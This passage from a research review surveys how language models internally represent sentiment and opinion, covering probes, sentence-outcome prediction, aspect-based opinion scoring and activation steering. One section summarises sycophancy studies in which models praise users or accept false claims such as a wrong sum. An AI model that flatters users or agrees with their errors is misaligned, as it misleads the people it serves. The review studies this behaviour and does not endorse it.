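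If that is what the axis tracks, sentiment and opinion can share it without being the same thing. For the sentence "The service was dreadful," a model that also evaluates the service as dreadful should answer "negative" when asked about the sentence's sentiment and "support" when asked for its own view. Those answers are at opposite ends of the axis, although the sentence and the model's evaluation of the service are the same in both cases. A reading is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the model was asked. None of the tasks that define the axis was designed to test cases like this, where agreement and valence have opposite signs.

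In one test, Lu and colleagues went beyond forced choices and asked the model to evaluate 30 debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth, and write out its reasoning and a one-sentence conclusion. Steering along the axis moved the reasoning and the conclusion from opposition towards support, but the arguments got worse at the extremes. A judge model rated 66.7% of them as sound at the strongest negative setting and 36.7% at the strongest positive one. So the axis can influence an opinion in a longer text, at least when the prompt supplies a claim to accept or reject.

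Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, provide some counter-evidence. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used exchanges in which a user makes a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The reply may accept the error, compliment the user, do both or do neither. They computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference between average activations. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for agreement in every layer (cosine below 0.2). Adding the praise vector increased praise and hardly affected agreement, and the reverse also held. To reduce the chance that the praise direction only tracked positive adjectives, they varied the wording and included weak compliments such as "perfectly adequate" as decoys. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also treats praise and agreement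 as behaviours that can occur separately.

However, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to isolate sycophancy captured agreement in general, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues describe. The effect of steering with this direction also depended on the prompt's wording. It reduced correct agreement about hard facts by 30% when the question was worded neutrally but by only 3% when it was worded casually.

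These results conflict less directly than the papers' titles suggest. Lu and colleagues took their readings just before a verdict, while Vennemeyer and colleagues took theirs at the end of a finished sentence and studied praise for the user, not for the thing under discussion. Still, "You are brilliant" is a positive evaluation, so a general axis of evaluation should pick it up. The safer conclusion is that models have a common signal for favourable and unfavourable answers, but it does not cover every evaluation they write.

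### Predicting how a sentence will end

In the work described so far, the sentiment was already in the text or the answer was the next token. Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, instead used the activations partway through a sentence to predict the sentiment of the whole sentence.

Researchers ran GPT-2 large, already an old model at the time, on about two million sentences, nearly all from Reddit. At each token they saved the final layer's activation, a vector of 1,280 numbers. A separate sentiment classifier scored each complete sentence from −1 to 1, as the probability that it was positive minus the probability that it was negative. The researchers then trained a small network to predict that score from the activation at each earlier token.

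A beginning like "I think this is" can lead to praise or abuse, and an average of the two would be about 0, a score that few of the actual sentences might receive. Gagne and Dayan therefore predicted *quantiles* instead of a single score. The 5% quantile is the score below which 5% of sentences with this beginning should fall. The network outputs ten quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points.

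To learn the quantiles, the network minimises a loss that penalises errors in the two directions differently. If *y* is the final score and *q* is the predicted α-quantile at some token, the loss for that prediction is

|1[*y* < *q*] − α| × *H*(*y* − *q*)

summed over all tokens and all ten values of α. The term 1[*y* < *q*] equals 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. *H*(*u*) is ½*u*² for errors of up to *k* = 0.001 and *k*(|*u*| − ½*k*) for larger ones, so apart from tiny errors it grows in proportion to the size of the miss.

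Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for the 95% quantile. If the sentence ends at 0.8, the error has a weight of 0.95. If it ends at 0.2, the error is the same size but has a weight of |1 − 0.95| = 0.05. Predicting too low is therefore weighted 19 times as heavily as predicting too high, so the network minimizes its loss by raising *q* until only one sentence in twenty ends above it.

The predicted distribution can widen and narrow again as a sentence goes on. The numbers in this example are invented:

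| Text so far | 5% | 25% | 75% | 95% | Distance from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The food was so | −0.95 | −0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| The food was so bland | −0.97 | −0.94 | −0.80 | −0.30 | 0.14 |

After "so", a judgement is clearly coming, but it could be positive or negative. "Bland" makes it negative, although the 95% quantile stays some way above the other quantiles because the sentence could still turn positive. Gagne and Dayan searched for the points where real predictions were widest and found textbook intensifiers ("so", "really", "extremely") as well as colloquial ones such as "honestly".

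They tested the predictors on a million new sentences by measuring how often the final score fell below each predicted quantile. For valence, these frequencies differed from their targets by less than 1 percentage point, even at the start of sentences. They trained separate predictors for determination, admiration, anxiety and annoyance, and the largest errors for these were between 2 and 7 points.

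Passing this test is less impressive than it sounds, because a predictor that ignored the sentence and always output the overall distribution of Reddit scores would also pass. The comparison for particular sentence beginnings is more informative. For the thousand most common beginnings, the largest gap between the predicted and actual quantiles averaged 0.1, and the distributions had quite different shapes. For example, scores for sentences that start with "Thank you" are heavily skewed, while scores for those that start with "This is the" split into two groups.

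The median prediction also dropped sharply at the word "but" after a positive beginning and rose sharply after a negative one. The outermost quantile had often covered this change in advance. At "but", the counts were within 1.8 points of their targets. The word increased predicted determination after a beginning about hardship and predicted admiration after criticism of a person, but not the other way around. In "The food was superb, but we waited an hour and nobody apologised", a prediction like this should start to fall before the sentence mentions the wait.

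Finally, Gagne and Dayan used the predictors to make GPT-2 write sentences from the tails of the distribution. Suppose the goal is a sentence from the most negative 5% of continuations of a prompt. For each candidate next token *x*, they estimated *w*(*x*), the share of the predicted scores after that token that would fall below the prompt's 5% quantile, and changed the token's probability to

*p*′(*x*) ∝ *w*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

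Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "great" has a probability of 0.10 and a *w* of 0.01, while "wrong" has a probability of 0.05 and a *w* of 0.20. The products are 0.001 and 0.010, so "great" goes from twice as likely as "wrong" to a tenth as likely. In a test with five prompts and 500 sentences per setting, most sentences fell beyond the target quantile for valence, but the method was less accurate for the four emotions.

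### Foretelling a model's own text

Humans wrote most of the sentences, so the predictors learned to use GPT-2's activations partway through a sentence to foretell how Reddit users tend to finish it, not how GPT-2 would. The generation experiment doesn't show how the activations relate to GPT-2's own writing either, because it changes the token probabilities from outside without intervening on the activations.

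The choice of layer matters too. Later positions don't read the final layer's output, so it can affect the rest of the sentence only through the sampled token. To predict the word after "The food was so", the model must assign high probability to both "good" and "bland". That alone produces a wide distribution of final scores, even if the model has no plan for the sentence. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that later tokens can use, but Gagne and Dayan didn't test them.

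Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, studied text that models wrote themselves. They trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the first word of the response, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their chat versions. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and which answer the model would choose after an explanation. The probes also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's stance on a factual claim would match the truth. The researchers tracked two of these attributes through the response, and accuracy for both was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

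A stance on a claim is close to an opinion, but the six attributes did not include sentiment. The baseline in the main results is random guessing, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from the subject of the prompt. For example, a probe can predict wrong answers by detecting which questions are hard, rather than any plan.

Exact wording is much harder to predict. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reported predictions clearly better than chance only for the next token. These results don't refute Gagne and Dayan, since a reader can often tell that a sentence will end negatively without knowing its last word.

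*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of how far ahead such information extends. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. A judge model divided the stories into events and labelled each event as a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Changes within a character include changes of feeling, but the labels don't record whether these were for better or worse. At the end of each event, probes predicted the kinds of event to come, and they beat the base rates for at least four events ahead in all four models.

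The researchers then gave the same task to predictors that had only the text so far, converted into vectors by a separate embedding model. Predictions from the activations were significantly better than those from both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. From the second event onwards, there was no clear sign that the activations held anything a reader couldn't get from the text so far.

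### Decodable and used

Activations are computed from text, so a probe can predict sentiment just by recovering the text's topic. In Gagne and Dayan's generated sentences, for example, the words their method made more likely included "gym" for determination and "test results" for anxiety. These are topics rather than evaluations, but they help predict mood because people write about them in particular moods. In restaurant reviews, "parking" might similarly predict a bad rating.

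There are two ways to guard against this. One is to hold the topic fixed, as the sentiment deltas do, although a matched pair still differs in its words. The other is to check how well the text predicts the label without the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), text features alone were 94% to 95% accurate at predicting one of the properties that the probes were supposed to detect.

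If a probe passes both checks, the activations contain information about sentiment that is hard to get from the surface of the text, but the model may not use it. Later layers may use a different direction, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next word. Ablation tests whether the model uses the information, and Tigges and colleagues applied it to one-word classifications of reviews. Gagne and Dayan did not run a comparable test for the sentiment of unfinished sentences, and the usage study erased its tone and readership directions only from stored vectors, not from a model while it was writing.

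Steering is a weaker test, but it does show that being able to decode a feature doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Jung and colleagues added the probe's direction for events between characters to the activations of two of their models while the models wrote new stories. In OLMo, the share of such events rose or fell as intended at the two highest strengths, but the stories became somewhat worse. Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models, but steering it gave no comparable control in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. Perhaps Gemma doesn't use that direction, or perhaps the experiment used the wrong layer or strength. The probe's accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

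## Measuring the opinion a text expresses about its subject

Researchers have to measure the opinion in a response to compare it with a probe's reading. For a one-word answer, the logit difference is enough. For free text, a person or program has to read the response and score its opinion of a particular target or aspect. Otherwise, praise for a restaurant's food and a complaint about its service cancel out.

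### Four entries for each opinion

Researchers in aspect-based sentiment analysis have worked on this problem for years, mostly with customer reviews. Their standard record of an opinion has four entries:

- the target, meaning the words that name the thing judged;
- the aspect category, a label from a fixed list;
- the opinion expression, meaning the words that carry the judgement;
- the polarity, which is usually positive, negative or neutral.

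Liu's record, described in the first section, also included the holder and the time. The four-part record drops both and adds the opinion expression, so that a reader can check the score against the text. The restaurant sentence, "The food was superb, but we waited an hour and nobody apologised", gives two records. The scores in the last two columns are invented and use a scale explained below.

| Target | Aspect category | Opinion expression | Polarity | Valence | Arousal |
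|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | FOOD#QUALITY | superb | positive | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| NULL | SERVICE#GENERAL | we waited an hour and nobody apologised | negative | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The entries in the second row depend on the definitions used. White and Shimorina write NULL when a text doesn't name its target, and they count any sequence of words that justifies the polarity as an opinion expression, which includes the complaint. Under a narrower definition, an opinion expression must be a word or phrase that expresses sentiment about a named aspect, and it is unclear what to enter.

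Extracting complete records is difficult. White and Shimorina counted a record as correct only if all four entries matched the human annotation. On feedback about their company's products, a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task scored 31.5 out of 100. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024 that they prompted without further training, scored 4.9. When they also accepted opinion expressions that partly overlapped with the human ones, the scores rose to 43.8 and 10.9.

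Models also altered the words they were supposed to copy, for example by correcting a customer's spelling. White and Shimorina replaced each altered quotation with the most similar passage in the original text.

### Scores instead of labels

"I love this dish" and "the food is acceptable" are both positive but express very different opinions. To capture such differences, Yu, Becker and colleagues (2026) replaced polarity with two scores in *SemEval-2026 Task 3*, part of a series of competitions in which teams try to solve the same language-processing problem. Valence runs from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive), with 5 as neutral, and arousal runs from 1 (sluggish) to 9 (excited). *The Classics at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) gives the example "The battery life is amazing", which has a valence of 8.50 and an arousal of 7.20.

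Five people rated each aspect, and the organisers averaged their ratings. Most of the data came from reviews of restaurants, laptops and hotels. A separate track covered 11,746 targets in texts about politics and the environment, so the same method can also score opinions about policies.

When a program receives the aspects and only has to score them, the organisers measure its root mean square error:

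√[ (1/*N*) × Σ ((*V*′ − *V*)² + (*A*′ − *A*)²) ]

*V* and *A* are the human scores for an aspect, *V*′ and *A*′ are the predictions, and the sum covers all *N* aspects. Suppose a program predicts a valence of 8.0 and an arousal of 6.5 for the food, but misses most of the complaint about the service and predicts 4.0 and 5.0 for it. The squared errors are 0.5 for the food and 6.25 for the service, so the root mean square error is √3.375, or about 1.84.

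The winning system on English restaurant reviews had an error of 1.10, compared with 2.15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a large general-purpose model that received one worked example in its prompt. Studies of model opinions usually rely on prompted judges, so their measurements may also be inaccurate. But some of the gap may only reflect how the annotators used the scale, because a judge that ranks every aspect correctly but avoids extreme scores would still have a large error.

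A different measure applies when the program must also find the records. A record earns nothing unless its target, category and opinion expression all match the human ones. (One version of the task leaves out the category.) If they do match, it earns

1 − √((*V*′ − *V*)² + (*A*′ − *A*)²) / √128

where √128 is the largest possible distance on the two scales. The final score, called continuous F1, is the harmonic mean of two ratios: the total credit divided by the number of human records, and the total credit divided by the number of predicted records. If the program in the example finds both restaurant records, it earns 0.94 for the food and 0.78 for the service, which gives a continuous F1 of 0.86. If it finds only the food, the result is 0.63.

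This measure gives partial credit even when a program mistakes criticism for praise. A program that finds a complaint and scores its arousal correctly, but gives it a valence of 8.0 instead of 2.0, still earns 0.47 for that record. Studies of whether a model praised or criticised something should count these reversals separately.

Valence is also easier to score than arousal. *LOGSIGMA at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Hikal, Becker and Gipp, 2026) describes a system that won on five of the datasets. Across 15 datasets, its predictions correlated with the human scores at an average of 0.84 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

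### Finding the words that carry an opinion

A program can also search for the opinion expression directly. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, give each token *i* a relevance score for the chosen aspect:

*r*ᵢ = α₁ × proximity + α₂ × grammatical connection + α₃ × attribution

Proximity depends on the token's distance from the aspect word. Grammatical connection reflects how the sentence's syntax links the two. Attribution, which is optional, estimates how much the token influenced a classifier that judged the sentiment towards the aspect. The α values are weights. The program selects the unbroken stretch of text with the highest total score. (If every token has a positive score, that stretch is always the whole sentence. In practice the method needs a length limit or negative scores for irrelevant words, and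 the formula includes neither.)

The method should select "superb" for the food, since it is close to "food" and describes it. It has no starting point for the service, because the sentence contains no word for service. Without attribution scores, the program falls back on the clause that contains the aspect word, which fails for the service for the same reason.

Rafiuddin and colleagues edit the selected words to reverse one opinion and leave the others unchanged, so an edit might replace "superb" with "dreadful" but keep the complaint. Among the edits that passed their automatic filters, 91.1% preserved the sentiment towards the other aspects, compared with 77.9% when the program rewrote the whole sentence.

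The edited pairs can also test programs that score opinions. The best of four aspect-sentiment classifiers was 87.2% accurate on the original sentences, but its prediction for the edited aspect changed in only 72.1% of pairs. A scorer with good overall accuracy can therefore miss more than a quarter of reversals. Some of these misses may come from faulty pairs, since a classifier was also used to select the edits that had worked.

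None of this shows where an opinion comes from inside a model. The attribution score describes the classifier that reads the text, which is usually not the model that wrote it. If a chatbot wrote the restaurant sentence, the complaint is in the words from "we waited" to "apologised". The method doesn't examine the chatbot's activations before and during those words, where the computation that produced them took place.

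### Ask for a description, then score it

Even a response to a neutral question may express an opinion, because the writer has to choose which facts to include. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured such opinions in two steps. They first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the response to the same model in a new conversation, said that someone had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive". In the example they print, Claude rated its own description as neutral.

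They applied this to 3,991 political figures, 19 models and the six official languages of the United Nations. The scores varied with the prompt language and the region where the model was made. For example, American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians than Chinese models prompted in Chinese were. That comparison changes the model and the language together, so it can't separate their effects.

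The neutral request resembles ordinary use and doesn't push the model to take a side. The scoring step is weaker because the question names Snowden, so the judge may answer from what it already associates with him instead of from the text. The judge is the same model that wrote the description, which makes it hard to tell whether a score reflects the text or those associations.

### What VIBE measured

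Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, extended this approach and also tested the scoring. They collected 2,613 targets from Wikidata, including people, countries, religions, organisations, ideologies and historical events, and labelled 60% of them as politically, socially or historically sensitive. Six models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, each wrote a short evaluative response about every target, producing 15,678 texts.

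Judge models scored the texts in three ways. The favourability score is a single number for how positively the text presents the target. For the whole-response scores, the judge rated the text's emotional tone without being told which target to consider. For the target-directed scores, the judge rated the feeling expressed towards the named target. The whole-response and target-directed scores each cover valence, arousal and dominance (power or control as opposed to weakness). All scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

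#### Favourability and valence

Favourability and target-directed valence agree best when a text states a verdict. Their correlation was 0.949 in the short evaluative responses and 0.875 when the researchers asked for a neutral description instead. It was 0.759 in their replication of Buyl and colleagues' method, which used 129,181 descriptions of political figures. The choice of targets may explain part of the drop in the replication, because correlations tend to be lower when the things being compared are more alike.

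Chetvergov and colleagues argue that a favourability score misses too much. One of their main examples is the Rohingya, a persecuted people from Myanmar. In neutral descriptions, the Rohingya scored 0.93 for favourability but 0.00 for both valence and dominance. Theodore Roosevelt had nearly the same favourability (1.00) but scored 0.96 for valence and 0.97 for dominance.

The example supports the paper's argument less than it appears to. A sympathetic account of persecution describes terrible events, but it doesn't express a low opinion of the victims. The judge was supposed to score the feeling towards the Rohingya but seems to have scored their suffering instead. "The waiter was miserable" raises the same problem. As a measure of what the text's author thinks of the target, 0.93 is the better score.

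They also report hidden affect, meaning strong arousal or extreme dominance, in 41% of the texts with neutral valence. The share fell below 1% when two judges had to agree that a text showed it, so the 41% mostly reflects the choice of judge.

#### Whole response or named target

For 15,626 of the texts, the researchers compared the whole-response scores with the target-directed scores from the same judge. They treated each set of three scores as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. The two points for a text were 0.240 apart on average, out of a maximum possible distance of about 1.73.

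Replacing one judge with another had almost as large an effect. On texts from five of the models, the target-directed scores of Qwen3.6 and GPT-4o mini differed by an average of 0.232. The table shows how closely judges and humans agreed on each of the three dimensions.

| Comparison | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, whole response and target | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.170 |
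| Average difference, two judges | 0.047 | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| Correlation, two judges | 0.954 | 0.418 | 0.573 |
| Correlation, judge and average human | 0.944 | 0.773 | 0.863 |
| Correlation, two humans | 0.798 | 0.495 | 0.702 |

Valence is the only dimension where the difference between the two ways of scoring is clearly larger than the difference between judges. It is also the dimension closest to an opinion, so the result still supports naming the target. Naming it matters most for texts about things that most writers condemn. The two valence scores for a response about racism, for example, differed by 0.72. A calm, principled condemnation can have a mild overall tone and still be very negative about racism.

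Even if researchers name the restaurant as the target, a single score would combine the text's opinions of the food and the service, so they would have to ask about each one.

#### How far to trust the judge

The judge's valence scores had a correlation of 0.944 with the human scores on 325 targets, each annotated by four people. The annotators chose up to three emotion labels for each text, and the researchers converted the labels into scores. The judge agreed with the humans' average better than the humans agreed with each other, in part because averaging four people's scores removes much of their individual variation.

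The figure has limits. The writer and the judge were both Qwen models, a pairing that the researchers avoided in the main study. The targets also ranged from Shakespeare to the Khmer Rouge, and a judge can achieve a high correlation by separating admired targets from reviled ones. It is less clear whether the judge can rank two fairly neutral descriptions. This matters for interpretability research, where an intervention may change a response only slightly. About 40% of all valence scores in the study were neutral, which suggests that the judge makes few fine distinctions in the middle of the scale. Chetvergov and colleagues didn't check the favourability scores or the whole-response scores against human judgments.

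Agreement between judges was weak for arousal (0.418) and dominance (0.573), and human annotators disagreed about these dimensions too. The researchers recommend using such scores only to rank texts, not as exact values.

Simpler tools did worse on valence. The researchers averaged the valence of the words in each text, using a published list of word ratings, and the averages had a correlation of only about 0.60 with the judge's scores. A word list doesn't show which target a word describes, and averaging its ratings would miss the implicit complaint about the service.

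#### The effect of the request

Chetvergov and colleagues then varied the conditions under which the models wrote and measured how much the target-directed scores moved. Changing the situation in the prompt moved them by 0.342 on average. Changing the type of task moved them by 0.151, the depth of a role-play by 0.085, the topic of the surrounding dialogue by 0.032, and the language of the instructions by 0.028.

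Some of the situations were strongly emotional. Gemma 4's text about the racing driver Ayrton Senna had a valence of 0.00 in a situation labelled "anger-hostile" and 1.00 in one labelled "breaking-news". A hostile scene tends to produce hostile text, so the large average for situations is not very surprising.

The kind of change to the request explained 14.1% of the variance in these movements, and the choice of model explained 1.0%. Even with their combination included, 80.9% remained unexplained. The researchers conclude that published scores should always state the request that produced them. That advice is sound, but the percentages describe how far the scores moved, so they don't show that the six models express similar opinions. In descriptions of the Uyghurs, for example, valence ranged from 0.00 for Gemma 4 to 0.70 for GigaChat.

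### Surveys and free text

An older method uses no judges. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave an Anthropic model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared the probability it assigned to each answer with how people in different countries had answered. On the question of whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American respondents chose it.

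Like the logit difference, this measurement is exact and needs no interpretation, but the answer options may force the model to express an opinion it wouldn't otherwise express. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys weren't designed for language models and have limited validity when used on them.

In one of their examples, the question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model's most likely answer was "Depends on the situation", with a probability of 67.3%. In the accompanying text, the model added that, as an AI system, it had no personal beliefs on such issues. The survey answer would count as a moderate opinion, but someone reading the text might classify it as a refusal to give one.

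Buyl and colleagues chose free text partly because of earlier evidence against questionnaires. Models tend to choose options in certain positions, and their answers to political questions can change with the wording, especially on controversial topics. But Buyl and colleagues didn't compare free-text and questionnaire answers from the same models. Neither did Durmus and colleagues or Chetvergov and colleagues. Their studies give good reasons to expect differences but don't measure how large the differences are.

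Comparing survey answers directly with free-text scores would require repeating both measurements with different wordings, because two unreliable measures can't agree closely. If repeated survey answers correlate at 0.7 with each other, and repeated free-text scores do too, the expected correlation between survey answers and free-text scores is at most √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7, even if both reflect the same opinion.

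Lu and colleagues derived their judgement axis from answers to questions with fixed options. If such answers differ from the opinions a model expresses in free text, an axis that predicts the answers may not predict the text.

### Where scores go wrong

A missing opinion is easy to mistake for a neutral one. A valence of 5 is right for "The service was average", which expresses a neutral opinion, but wrong for a response that never mentions the service. Chetvergov and colleagues have the judge record whether the text covers the target and quote the passages that support the score. They excluded texts with poor coverage when comparing whole-response scores with target-directed scores. White and Shimorina's NULL entry prevents implicit complaints from being counted as missing opinions.

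Text that mixes praise and criticism can also look neutral, as when a response calls the waiters charming but slow. White and Shimorina label such text "mixed". Recording the opinions of the waiters' manner and speed separately preserves more information.

A judge can also find opinions where there are none. In *Opinion Units*, Häglund and Björklund (2025) had language models extract opinions from reviews, along with supporting excerpts. The main errors were excerpts with too little context and factual statements mistaken for opinions. Readers can catch both by checking the excerpts. Some errors will remain under any setting, because a judge that never treats a factual statement as an opinion will miss opinions implied by facts, such as the hour's wait.

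A text can also report other people's opinions. "Several reviewers called the service dreadful" is negative about the service, but the writer may not agree. The four-part record can't capture this difference because it omits Liu's entry for the opinion holder. The obvious remedy is to restore that entry and score only the writer's opinions. Buyl and colleagues do something similar by asking what the writer probably thinks. A question about the feeling "towards the target" doesn't specify whose feeling it is.

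Sarcasm is harder to score, and none of these schemes has an entry for it. For example, "Only an hour's wait, how lovely" is a complaint. Even careful human readers disagree about such language. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Busetto and Delmonte on irony in Shakespeare's sonnets, where agreement was about 65%. For now, the best option is probably to have people read a sample of the texts and report how often the judge took sarcasm literally.

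Refusals should not receive a score, so Chetvergov and colleagues flag them. But dropping them can distort the results. If a model declines to discuss the politicians it would otherwise criticise, the remaining texts will look too favourable. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate for each kind of target.

A judge may favour text from its own family of models. Chetvergov and colleagues had Gemma 4 score the Qwen model's texts and Qwen3.6 score the rest, with GPT-4o mini as a check. This removes self-judgement, but any difference between Qwen and the other writers may now come from the change of judge. Having every judge score every text would separate differences between writers from differences between judges. It would also require more scoring, which matters most when an experiment involves thousands of interventions that each produce a new text.

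Judges are usually checked against human scores, but it matters who provides those scores. Imamovic and colleagues compared linguistics students, an experienced linguist and several language models on evaluative sentences in TED talks. The students agreed poorly with each other, and the models agreed best with the experienced linguist, so a judge that disagrees with untrained annotators isn't necessarily wrong.

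### A measurement recipe

1. List the targets and aspects before generating any text, and write several versions of the request, including at least one that asks only for a neutral description.
2. For each text, record every opinion about a listed aspect, with its holder and the exact words that express it. Check that these words appear in the text.
3. Score the valence of each of the writer's own opinions separately. Ask what the writer thinks of the aspect and not how pleasant the events are. Leave out arousal and dominance unless the research question needs them.
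4. Use different codes for "not mentioned", "neutral", "mixed" and "refused".
5. Use at least two judges from model families that didn't write the texts, and have each judge score all of them. If the texts come from a steering experiment, don't tell the judges which ones were steered.
6. Test the judges on pairs of texts that differ in their opinion of one aspect, and compare their scores with those of trained readers on texts from the same study.
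7. Publish the requests, the judges' instructions and the refusal rates with the scores, and count reversals of praise and criticism separately from small errors.

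## Steering the representation and scoring the text

Once researchers can score opinions in free text, they can test whether changing a model's activations while it writes also changes the opinions it expresses. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the value of this "sentiment neuron" as it wrote.

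Later work on transformers used directions instead of single units. Turner and colleagues, in *Activation Addition* (2023), ran GPT-2 on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a new text, which shifted the continuation towards "Love".

### The steering formula

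A vector from two prompts also contains whatever else distinguishes those prompts. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies a common refinement, contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of examples. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations for the two members of a pair at the same layer, the steering vector is

*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

summed over all *N* pairs. During generation, the program replaces the activation *x* at each chosen position with

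*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

The sign of α sets the direction of the push, and the size of α sets its strength. If activations contained only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for texts that praise a restaurant and (1, 2) for texts that criticise it, *v* would be (2, −1). With α = −0.5, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (1, 1.5), which is closer to the average for criticism.

The same α can make a small change in one layer and a large change in another, because typical activation length varies between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length.

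Several of the experiments below steer with the weights of a probe instead of a difference of means. Probes often read a property more accurately, but the best direction for reading isn't always the best for steering. Suppose one number in the activation, *A*, rises with positive sentiment and the length of the text, while another, *B*, rises only with length. A probe for sentiment will learn to read *A* − *B*, because subtracting *B* cancels the effect of length. But steering along the probe's weights raises *A* and lowers *B*, which pushes the model towards text that is more positive and shorter. If the positive and negative examples are equally long, the difference of means changes only *A* and avoids this side effect.

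### Pushing the tone

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) had people rate text that LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct wrote under steering. To find a steering vector, they recorded the model's activations while it labelled the emotions in Reddit comments, and trained probes to tell pairs of emotions apart. They used the weights of the probe for joy and anger, scaled to length 1, as the vector. They added it at every token in three of the 80 layers, chosen because the probe's accuracy rose most sharply there. Steering a large share of the layers had always produced incoherent text.

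The prompt was only "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences without knowing how the model had been steered. Both scales ran from 1 to 10, and a valence of 5 was neutral.

| Steered towards | Average valence | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The raters agreed closely on valence, with correlations of at least 0.94 between any two of them. But the low score for anger comes mostly from garbled swearing, which has a very low valence without criticising anything in particular. Only about half the words in the anger sentences were recognisable English, and around 40% of the recognisable words were expletives.

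The experiment also had no unsteered sentences for comparison. A chatbot asked for a sentence about nothing in particular may write something pleasant anyway, so it is unclear how much the joy vector contributed.

Choi and Weber suspected that the anger vector pushed activations into a region the model rarely visits. In their analysis, positive and negative emotions lay along the two arms of a V, with neutral at the point, so a straight push from joy to anger would cross the gap between the arms. They tried going through neutral instead, adding one vector towards neutral and another from neutral to the target emotion. With anger as the target, this raised the share of recognisable words from 46% to 53% but left coherence about the same (2.40, compared with 2.47). With joy as the target, it lowered valence from 7.88 to 6.70.

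If the program adds both vectors in the same layer, the resulting activation is the same as if it had added their sum in one step, so the activation never passes through neutral. This may explain why the intended step through neutral had so little effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues did more to remove unrelated content from their vectors for 171 emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from the vectors.

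The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol they took for back pain. The readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the rest of the text stayed nearly the same. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering with the vectors produces text that fits the emotion.

Some of that effect may come from vocabulary. When the researchers converted the vectors directly into logits, the "sad" vector produced high logits for tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Adding that vector could therefore make a restaurant review gloomier without making it more critical of the restaurant.

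### Steering at the words that name a target

Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues comes closer to changing how the model evaluates a particular thing. They asked the model to choose between two activities, labelled A and B, and compared the logits of the two letters. They then calculated Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, from all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

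How strongly an emotion vector was active on the words for an activity correlated with the activity's Elo score, at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for "hostile". For half of the activities, the researchers then steered the model by adding a vector only at the tokens that named the activity. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that correlated more positively with the scores also tended to raise them more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

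This fits Li and colleagues' evidence that Llama-2 aggregates sentiment at the word for the aspect it has to evaluate. Adding the vector at a target's name may change the evaluation of that target and not just the general tone. However, the output here was a single letter. Elo scores are also relative, so they can't show whether the model's evaluation of the unsteered activities stayed the same.

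### Pushing a political position

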